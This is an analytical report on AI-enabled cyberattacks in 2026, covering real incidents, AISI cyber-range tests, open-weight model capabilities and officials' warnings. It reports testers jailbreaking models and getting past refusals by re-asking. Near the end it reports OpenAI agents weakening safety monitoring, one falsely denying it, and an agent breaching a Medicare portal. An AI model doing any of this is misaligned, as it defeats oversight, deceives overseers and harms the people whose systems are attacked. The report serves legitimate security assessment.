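Attackers may gain more from flaws that already have patches. In November, Google and its subsidiary Mandiant reported finding a system on an attacker's server that monitored popular web applications for security updates. It automatically turned the updates into exploits and launched them, which can leave users only hours to install a patch, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, attributes this to a single system, so the finding doesn't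 show how common the practice is. But Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that Google saw both state groups and criminals increasingly adopt systems of several cooperating agents.

An attack on the Taiwanese government in July may have caused more damage than the one on the universities, but the public evidence for it is thinner. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says that AI agents run by a suspected China-linked operator started from one government website, mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in four days. This account comes from Dream, an Israeli security company, via the Financial Times. Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026) says the attack was apparently the first fully autonomous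 operation of its kind, but also describes human oversight as minimal, which implies there was some.

Other attackers still had to do some of the work themselves. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to automate the search for targets. The automated attack stalled at login barriers, and the hacker continued by hand, using the information the AI had gathered. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so an American company can't stop this kind of attacker by closing an account.

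### How far to trust these reports

AI companies can read their customers' requests, but they often can't see what happened on the victim's network. Security companies investigate the victim's machines or the attacker's servers, and usually have to guess what AI contributed. Amazon's case is unusually strong because its analysts had the instructions and the results. Academics publish their methods in more detail and have less to sell, but Collier and his colleagues studied only open forums.

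The companies benefit from dramatic accounts. Anthropic's espionage report argues that the same abilities that help attackers make Claude crucial for defence, and Google's May report promotes its AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. Both may be right about defence, but their customers are more likely to buy if the threat sounds new. In November 2025 Anthropic claimed to have seen the first autonomous attack, and Dream made the same claim in its account of Taiwan the following summer. Small inconsistencies also suggest haste. The August 2025 report gives $500,000 as the highest ransom demand in one place but says elsewhere that some demands exceeded it.

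News coverage adds some exaggeration. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations and two Chinese undergraduates ran the search for zero-days. But Anthropic's count included planned targets, and Anthropic said only that two of the group's members were undergraduates.

The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that nobody could verify Anthropic's September report. The complaint was partly true. Unlike the 2025 espionage report, the new one included technical traces, and Anthropic pointed out that Microsoft had described in July the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the attacks happened, but it doesn't by itself confirm how much of the work AI did.

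Companies publish the cases they find most striking, and Anthropic says its examples aren't typical. Without knowing how many attacks failed, or how many succeeded without AI, nobody can calculate from these reports how much AI has increased the damage.

The reports probably also miss some of the most successful attackers. Amazon and Google learned about their autumn cases because somebody had left a server open to the internet, and Anthropic can monitor only people who use Claude. A careful intelligence service with its own model and a secured server would not appear in any of these reports. Typical attackers may therefore be less capable than the published cases suggest, while the best may have done more.

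### Why a few attackers matter

The average criminal's gain from AI can be a poor measure of the danger, as some invented numbers show. Suppose AI helps 10,000 small-time fraudsters, who each steal $10,000 a year, to steal 5% more. Their victims lose an extra $5 million a year. Now suppose one skilled group uses AI to break into a software company, reaches 1,000 of its customers and costs each of them $50,000. That group causes $50 million of damage, but its members would be only a few of the thousands of people in a survey of criminals.

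The second part of this example is plausible. Besides the theft from 200 customers, Anthropic describes an attack on another software provider in which the intruder took data from thousands of the provider's customer organisations. Criminals attacked shared suppliers long before they had AI, but AI lets a small team understand each customer's systems and sort stolen data more quickly. The time this work took used to limit how many victims a team could handle.

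A flaw in widely shared software can have a similar effect. In October 2026, researchers hurried to patch a major flaw that AI had discovered in PHP. Booth (2026) reports in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* that details leaked while they were working and attempts to exploit the flaw surged. As the title implies, there was no disaster. The attackers didn't need to find the flaw themselves because they could start from the leaked details.

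Skilled people can now also produce attacks that used to be rare and expensive. The same month, XBOW took six days to combine three flaws in Chrome into an exploit that could run code on a Windows computer, using a publicly available OpenAI model. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) put the exploit's value at $250,000. Google has fixed the flaws. XBOW's staff are experts, so their success is weak evidence of what beginners can do, but a state hacking unit or a rich ransomware group can hire experts too.

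If capable groups are gaining a lot, investigators should find more zero-days in real attacks on browsers, phones and operating systems, where exploits have been scarce, and more records like Cairn's that show AI finding them. The time between a break-in and the theft of data should also fall across a security company's whole caseload, and each group should be able to attack more victims at once. Small groups without state backing should start causing damage that only states could cause before. The more than 600 cases Sophos reviewed for its 2026 report showed no such jump.

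Later statistics suggest the opposite. At the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws. Such figures are more useful than another striking case, but faster exploitation could come from many ordinary criminals copying the same exploit or from a few expert teams. To show which, investigators would have to publish how many groups are responsible and how many victims each has.

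Even good statistics will arrive late. Amazon took ten weeks to publish what it found on an open server, and some victims of espionage never learn that anyone broke in. The public record in December 2026 mostly describes what attackers did in the summer and early autumn, with the AI models they had then.

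## What did the AI Security Institute's attack tests show?

Laboratory tests can give earlier warning than reports of real attacks, because testers can try a model before its release and watch everything it does. The 32-step attack that Beaumont described at the showcase came from such a test. AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real intruder has to carry out many steps in sequence across several machines, so AISI also built cyber ranges, simulated networks where it can safely test whole attacks.

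### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

Beaumont's example took place on a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to identify the machines, exploit their weaknesses, steal login details and use them to move from one machine to the next until it reaches a protected database. This is the attack that Beaumont described as 32 steps and 20 hours of expert work.

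The network was an easy target. Its designers had built in a route to the database through a chain of vulnerabilities. Nobody was monitoring the network, it lacked the defensive software that companies often have, and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten runs and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI stopped each run after 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mythos was still making progress then, so it would probably have finished more runs with a higher limit.

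The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* confirms that Beaumont's "second model" was GPT-5.5, which finished two of ten runs. The difference between two and three is almost no evidence that one model is better. A model with a 30% long-run success rate would finish two or fewer of ten runs about 38% of the time, and AISI's later figure for GPT-5.5 was three of ten. The models were also close on the hardest puzzles, where GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, though AISI's April report had put Mythos at 73%.

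This near tie seems odd, given that Mythos was well ahead in the exploit-building tests. One likely reason is that success on the range depends on patience and planning, since its vulnerabilities are there to be found, while breaking into a modern browser takes more invention. Another is that AISI had first tested an early version of Mythos. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. If its chance of finishing each run were still 30%, it would do that well only about one time in twenty.

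The newer version of Mythos was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten runs. GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos had both got stuck on the ordinary computers an intruder must get through to reach the industrial equipment, so their failure was little evidence about whether they could attack the equipment itself.

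By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 came close to completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Once the best models nearly always finish a range, it can no longer show which of them is better.

Beaumont's remarks, as Computer Weekly printed them, were accurate but left out that seven of Mythos's first ten runs had failed and that the network had no defenders. AISI was more careful in writing, concluding that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access and told it to attack. AISI could not be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

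### How quickly the models were improving

Counts of finished runs are hard to compare across years because the ranges change, so AISI also estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long a task can take a human expert before the model's success rate falls below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to solve 80% of hacking puzzles that take an expert that long, and a smaller share of longer ones.

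To get this number, AISI assigns an expert time to each puzzle in a collection, runs the model on them all and works out how its success rate depends on that time. It then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a horizon of *H* minutes grows to *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) minutes after *t* months.

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. Going from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day takes about five doublings, which is 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one.

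Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Data from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering in general, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Because METR uses different tasks, the agreement makes it less likely that AISI's trend resulted from the particular puzzles it chose.

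The estimates are less solid for the newest models. Only six of the puzzles take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so AISI could tell that their horizons were long but not how long. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its puzzles and estimated the times for the rest. The choice of models matters less, because the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model from before Mythos is left out.

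The horizon also depends on how many tokens the testers let a model use. AISI allowed 2.5 million per puzzle, a fortieth of its limit on the ranges, so it could compare old and new models. Without that limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The published numbers therefore understate what the models can do with more time and money.

Many attackers also don't need an 80% success rate. A model that succeeds in only 30% of its attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries, if the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the failures. An attacker with a long list of possible victims can try the next one after a failure. But an attacker targeting one well-guarded company may have to stop if a failed attempt raises the alarm, so reliability matters a lot to them.

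### Models that anyone can download

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the same tests to estimate when people outside the leading companies would have comparable tools. It compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. These gaps give the lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025.

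When the best models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a larger gap in ability than it suggests. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model that is four to seven months behind can handle tasks only about half to a third as long. AISI also considers its range result weaker evidence than its puzzle result, because it had few ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, was five months behind on the puzzles. On The Last Ones, however, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best hacking models at the time.

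Running these models costs little. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, so it was not necessarily the best value. But on puzzles that it and Opus 4.5 always solved, DeepSeek's model cost 28 cents per puzzle, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI encountered almost no guardrails. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a puzzle, but the testers got around this by asking again.

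Evidence on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at first suggested that open-weight models would struggle to match the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The tests included ExploitBench, on which Mythos had done very well. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

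Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better, though on different tests. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October and made it available for download in November, so the lag was again about four or five months. Mythos 5 was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so by November people could download a model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. November was the end of the period that AISI's July estimate implied.

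On one of the new ranges, every machine had antivirus software and the designers had switched off weaker ways of logging in. AISI had to disable the safeguards on Mythos 5 for the comparison. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it, that the model refused nothing, and that each successful run cost about $42. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

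### "Zero Energy"

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the security design. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed.

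Zero Energy simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research. Its office computers, management systems and research computers are on three separate Windows networks, so an intruder who takes over one network doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators have to use a special workstation for their most powerful accounts. The machines sign or encrypt the messages they send each other and run software that looks for malicious programs.

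The model began on a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it. AISI told the model to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the research network's main administrator, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave it no advice on how to do this.

AISI also did not plant a way into Zero Energy. The Last Ones always had a solution, but specialists had tried to leave no opening in Zero Energy, so the models had to find weaknesses that the designers had overlooked or did not know about. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

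GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault in the testing equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The small samples hardly matter because the results were so uniform. Even a model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time.

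GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. News reports concentrated on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

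The jump from no successes to only successes matters to anyone running such a network, but it probably exaggerates how much the models had improved. A run on a range counts as a success only if the model gets through every stage. In an attack with 20 stages, a model that gets through each stage 85% of the time will finish only 4% of its runs, while one that gets through each stage 99% of the time will finish 82%. A model can therefore go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding by becoming more reliable at things it could already usually do.

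### How much the conditions helped

AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the abstract of its technical report. An ordinary customer would find the models harder to misuse. OpenAI reported that in its own jailbreaking tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, but about one request in twelve still got through.

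According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers had also taken six hours in the spring to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried, including requests for multi-step attacks. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Once a company releases a model's weights, users can permanently remove its safeguards. If the lag of four to seven months holds, somebody will release an open-weight model in the first half of 2027 that can beat Zero Energy.

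The testers also helped the models by mistake when they set up a router incorrectly. AISI had meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the error let a model skip that stage by making its connections look as if they came from inside the network. The results therefore don't show that either model could have got in from outside. Real companies make mistakes like this too, though, and the tests show what happened after one that neither the designers nor the NCSC's reviewers had caught.

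Zorz lists several other limits. AISI had to switch off a group of Windows protections, including one that makes stored passwords harder to steal, because they did not work well on simulated machines. This may have opened routes of attack that a real company could have closed, especially since the goal was to obtain a password. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November. Many organisations install updates slowly, so this gap is less unrealistic than it may seem.

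AISI says the models could have done better with a larger budget, better software around them, or a person steering them. Nobody measured how much a human attacker would gain from working with one of these models. The state hackers and criminals in Anthropic's reports worked that way.

### What Irregular found

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on real products. Irregular had earlier helped build AISI's puzzles. Its largest test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current software and devices, again without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

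| Predicted difficulty | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These are the same two models that scored zero and 100% on Zero Energy, but here the newer one solved about two and a half times as many challenges as the older one. This is probably a better measure of how much it improved. The difficulty levels are only predictions, and not very good ones, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

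GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during the tests. The most worrying, in a widely used open-source database system, would have let anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network run commands on it and read its data. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over an ordinary user's computer. A third let an app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the products' makers.

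Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is compatible with AISI's results, even though AISI calls Zero Energy hardened. Irregular often asked the model to break a single product whose makers may have spent years removing its flaws. A company network has many products and thousands of settings, so an intruder can look for a combination that nobody thought about and break in even if the best-protected parts would each withstand a direct attack.

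The distinction also matters for OpenAI's own rating, because a model counts as "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions that OpenAI set out when it delayed Astra. The first is that the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, important real-world systems without human help. Irregular's results give little support for that. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of this, and AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the threshold.

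### Hardened networks and defended companies

A network is hardened if its owner has left few openings, and defended if someone also notices intruders and responds. The Last Ones was neither hardened nor defended. Zero Energy was hardened, and its software could block some malicious programs automatically, but it had no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm, disconnect a machine or change a stolen password. AISI has not published any results on how a model performs against people who respond to its attack.

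To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack involves 30 actions that might each give the intruder away. If the defenders notice and react to 1% of these actions, the intruder finishes undisturbed 74% of the time, compared with 21% if they react to 5%. A model that runs one experiment after another, as Astra did on Zero Energy, may need far more than 30 such actions.

Irregular's results suggest that AI models may have improved less at staying hidden than at other skills. On exercises in evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was better at almost everything else Irregular measured. This gives defenders some reason for hope, but it is one result on a small set of exercises. Attackers are already working on the problem, and Midnight Blizzard automatically rewrites programs that have been detected.

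Defenders would also have to be quick. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run could start after a company's staff went home and finish before they returned the next morning. Its median run of 15.4 hours would give them part of a working day, if someone looked at the alarms as soon as they arrived. Alarms would be of little use to a company that checked them only twice a week.

Many real organisations are not well defended in this sense. CISA, the US cyber security agency, sends its own hackers to test organisations that run critical infrastructure. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two cases in which human attackers got deep into an organisation's networks. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases can't show how common this is, but for an organisation like the one that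 failed to do so, the absence of active defenders in AISI's tests is not very far from reality.

Real networks also differ from the ranges in ways that could help either attackers or defenders. Zero Energy was small, with no forgotten old equipment and no employees to trick into giving away a password. Those are among the weaknesses attackers exploit most often, so the typical company may be easier to break into. But AISI notes that most organisations now rely on outside companies for logins and security tools. An intruder would have to deal with those companies' defences too, and the range did not include any.

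The ranges don't test how well defenders clean up after a break-in, which is another weak point. In tests by the research organisation RAND, one AI model used the progress another had made earlier on the same system, which saved time and money. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* warns that agents could exploit a real company in the same way if it had only partly repaired the damage from an earlier attack. It also recommends that future tests include active defenders. AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with monitoring and real-time response.

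Until such results exist, the tests are most useful for showing which protections are no longer enough. After April, a company could not assume that an intruder inside a poorly protected network would need days of expert work to take it over. After December, it could not rely on careful configuration alone to stop an intruder who was already inside, so the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The tests don't show how many companies attackers will break into, because that also depends on who has the models, how they first get into a network and whether they can profit from what they find.

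### Whether such systems act as people intend

None of these tests addressed Beaumont's separate worry, that nobody fully knows how to make these systems act as intended, because the testers told the models to attack and measured how far they got. Most of the public evidence about that worry came from OpenAI's own agents. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, around the time of the showcase. According to Information Age, one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as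 permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said that it had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in carrying out their tasks. Similar persistence kept GPT-6 Astra working on Zero Energy for more than 40 hours.

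## How did the showcase differ from the public alarm?

In April and May 2026, central bankers, ministers and former security officials described Mythos far more dramatically than the showcase speakers did. But like Babuta, most of them wanted companies to find and fix their weaknesses sooner. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether attackers or defenders would benefit first, and how much criminals' lack of skill still protected everyone else.

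### Finance ministries and central banks

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. They wanted the banks to know about the possible risks of Mythos and similar models, and to protect their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), which relied on unnamed people who knew about the discussion. Three days later, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials "have figured everything out".

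None of the flaws Anthropic had described was specific to banks. The closest was a browser attack that let a criminal's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Officials still had reason to worry, because banks use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else, and trouble at one very large bank can spread to others.

On 14 April, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told an audience at Columbia University that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He asked central banks and regulators to work out quickly what the model, Mythos, meant for them. City AM's *Bank of England* presented his remarks as a claim that Mythos threatened the world economy as much as the war in Iran did. But in the words quoted, he only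 called Mythos a more recent challenge than the events in the Gulf. He also said that much about the threat to banks was still unknown.

Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), was more worried about defences. She told CBS News, in *IMF chief concerned about cybersecurity risks posed by Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that the world could not protect the international monetary system "against massive cyber risks". She wanted more attention to safeguards for financial stability and warned that "time is not our friend on this one".

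British regulators planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges within a fortnight, according to The Standard's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic latest AI model*. On 22 April, a group convened by the Bank of England met and announced that the financial industry was "prepared", as Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported. Three weeks later, the regulators sounded less confident. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British financial firms, warned in a joint statement that firms which had neglected basic security would probably become increasingly exposed. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) dates the statement to 15 May. The large institutions in the April group may have been ready while smaller firms were not, but the group's announcement is weak evidence of readiness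 because the industry was judging itself after a meeting.

The three authorities also said that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and worked faster and more cheaply. This was a fair description of how well Mythos found flaws, but it went further than AISI's April conclusion about whole attacks, which was only that Mythos could take over small, weakly defended networks. The authorities feared that attackers would use such models to exploit many flaws across a firm's systems at once. They asked firms to fix more flaws and fix them faster, to monitor the software they got from suppliers, and to consider automated defences. They noted that none of this was a new rule.

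### Ministers and former officials

In *AI cyber threats*, a letter to business leaders on 15 April, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) argued that the most serious attacks had until then depended on a few highly skilled criminals, but that AI models were becoming able to do the same work. They expected criminals to attack ordinary companies of every size. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly. They also asked companies to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government scheme for basic security, and to sign up for the NCSC's free warnings of possible attacks.

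The ministers cited AISI as saying that the models' abilities were doubling every four months, but AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months. Doubling every four months multiplies an ability by eight in a year, compared with 5.9 at the February rate.

Later in the letter, the ministers undercut their main argument by writing that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. If so, most attackers never needed the rare experts. AI could still make things worse by finding simple weaknesses in far more companies, but that is a different danger from ordinary criminals acquiring expert skills.

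The gloomiest professional advice came from the United States in the same week, in a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP. Its contributors included Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency, and Chris Inglis, a former National Cyber Director. According to CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with* (2026), the groups thought organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who could find and use flaws faster than defenders could patch them. They thought AI would help both sides, but attackers more, because a criminal can try a new tool without the caution and approvals that a large company needs. They urged defenders to adopt AI more quickly and to rewrite their plans for responding to break-ins.

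Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, also said in the same article that defenders had spent years on the programs people see. Meanwhile, he said, AI tools and elite hackers were finding flaws in forgotten places, such as routers that nobody is left to patch because their makers no longer exist.

Think tanks mostly shared this view. On 28 April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that finding flaws would become easy while fixing them stayed slow, which would favour attackers in the near term. But she thought it quite possible that large AI-driven attacks would not surge in the next three months, because few people had access to the best models. Her summary is more alarming than her forecast. In the summary, she calls an increase in attacks on known but unpatched flaws "likely" over the next months, but in the forecast she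 calls it only a "realistic possibility" three to 12 months ahead.

A guest commentator for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, argued that Mythos was an early example of a kind of model that would become widespread, and pointed to rival systems from OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group. If both sides had comparable tools, the commentator expected the advantage to go to whoever was better at what AI could not yet do, such as recruiting an insider.

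By early May there was some evidence to support the fear that such models would spread. In April, Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on AISI's tests. Axios recalled the estimate and warned that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

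### Fear of the models and fear of poor preparation

Some of these people were alarmed mainly by what the models could do, and others by how badly organisations were protected. Bailey's remark at Columbia was about the model, Georgieva's was about the financial system's defences, and Ellis's was about equipment that had been unsafe for years. The ministers and the British regulators worried about both.

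This affects what could have reassured them. If Mythos had been oversold, Bailey would have had less to fear from it, but a hospital that never updated its software would have been just as exposed to the methods criminals already used. A company that installs patches promptly is safer whether or not the models are as good as their makers claim.

Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, mostly emphasised preparation. In a speech on 22 April, he said the country faced a "perfect storm", according to ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* (2026). But he also argued that AI tools could be a "net positive" for security if developers prevented their misuse, Tidy reported in the BBC's *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'*. Horne expected AI to expose organisations that had neglected the basics, and told them to deal with the basics first.

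AISI had also published a joint blog post with the NCSC on using AI to protect systems and detect intruders. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presented this use of AI as the other side of the institute's research on attacks and expressed hope that defenders could keep an advantage. Babuta's optimism in May was therefore close to what British security officials were already saying, and seemed like dissent mainly in comparison with the central bankers' views.

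### The two sides compared

The table compares the three speakers' remarks, as Computer Weekly printed them, with the typical view of the alarmed officials and advisers. The last column is simplified, because the officials and advisers did not agree on everything.

| | Babuta | Collier | Beaumont | Alarmed officials and advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which attackers? | None named | Members of crime forums, mostly unskilled | None named; he described a model that hacks | Mainly criminals who gain expert abilities |
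| What evidence? | Mythos's improved abilities | Forum posts | A test on a simulated network | Anthropic's claims and AISI's tests |
| What period? | Present and near future | November 2022 to the end of 2025 | Spring 2026 | The following months and years |
| What about patching? | Companies can patch what they find | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Many organisations are too slow |
| What did they want done? | Companies should search their own systems | No request | Decisions based on what models can actually do | Attention from boards, basic security and faster fixes |

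Collier and the regulators seem to conflict mostly because they were discussing different periods. Collier measured what one group of criminals had done with older tools, while Bailey was asking what anyone might do with a stronger tool that hardly anyone had yet. His question could not be answered from the forum posts, but his worry was no reason to doubt Collier's findings.

Beaumont's institute had supplied the main independent evidence in the ministers' letter, so the showcase audience heard directly from one of the sources of the alarm. The ministers and the regulators were concerned about what people would do with the models, and did not discuss Beaumont's worry about human control of such systems.

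### What they really disagreed about

Collier and the ministers disagreed about what limits cyber crime. The ministers thought a shortage of experts holds it back, so a model that supplies expertise should lead to many more serious attacks. Collier thought most criminal groups already have the code they need and struggle with running servers, handling money and finding customers, so a model that is good at finding flaws would do little for most of them. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the ministers were writing about the most serious attacks and Collier about everyday crime. But they would expect different results once ordinary criminals can get a model as strong as Mythos, so later evidence can settle at least part of it.

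Babuta and the American advisers agreed that defenders should use AI. Babuta thought it could make everyone safer, but the advisers expected many organisations to fall behind even if they tried, because patching is slow. Babuta's view fits organisations such as Mozilla, while the advisers' view fits industrial sites. Chmura expected a temporary advantage for defenders with plenty of money, which allows for both outcomes.

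They also differed over who should have the models. Babuta's advice works only for companies that can use a model like Mythos. Hassett welcomed the delay of its release, and Axios, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that by early May the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access. A government can reasonably fear that each new user makes a leak or misuse more likely. But every company left out has to search its code with something weaker. None of the three speakers discussed this trade-off in their printed remarks.

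### Why they sounded so different

The showcase and the public alarm differed partly because regulators have to plan for events that will probably not happen. In an invented example, an AI-assisted attack has a 2% chance each year of stopping payments at several banks, which would cost the economy £20 billion. The expected loss is £400 million a year, enough to justify a stern warning, even though nothing would happen in 49 years out of 50. A researcher who studied criminals during one of those quiet years would correctly report that little had changed.

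Regulators also get more blame for failing to foresee a crisis than for giving an unnecessary warning. This gives them a reason to warn too often, especially when the warning imposes no new rules. In their letter, the ministers mentioned their cyber security bill, which was before Parliament, and praised AISI. The American report's main authors included the head of a security company and an official of SANS, which sells security training. None of this makes the warnings false, and several of the people who gave them had spent their careers dealing with real attacks.

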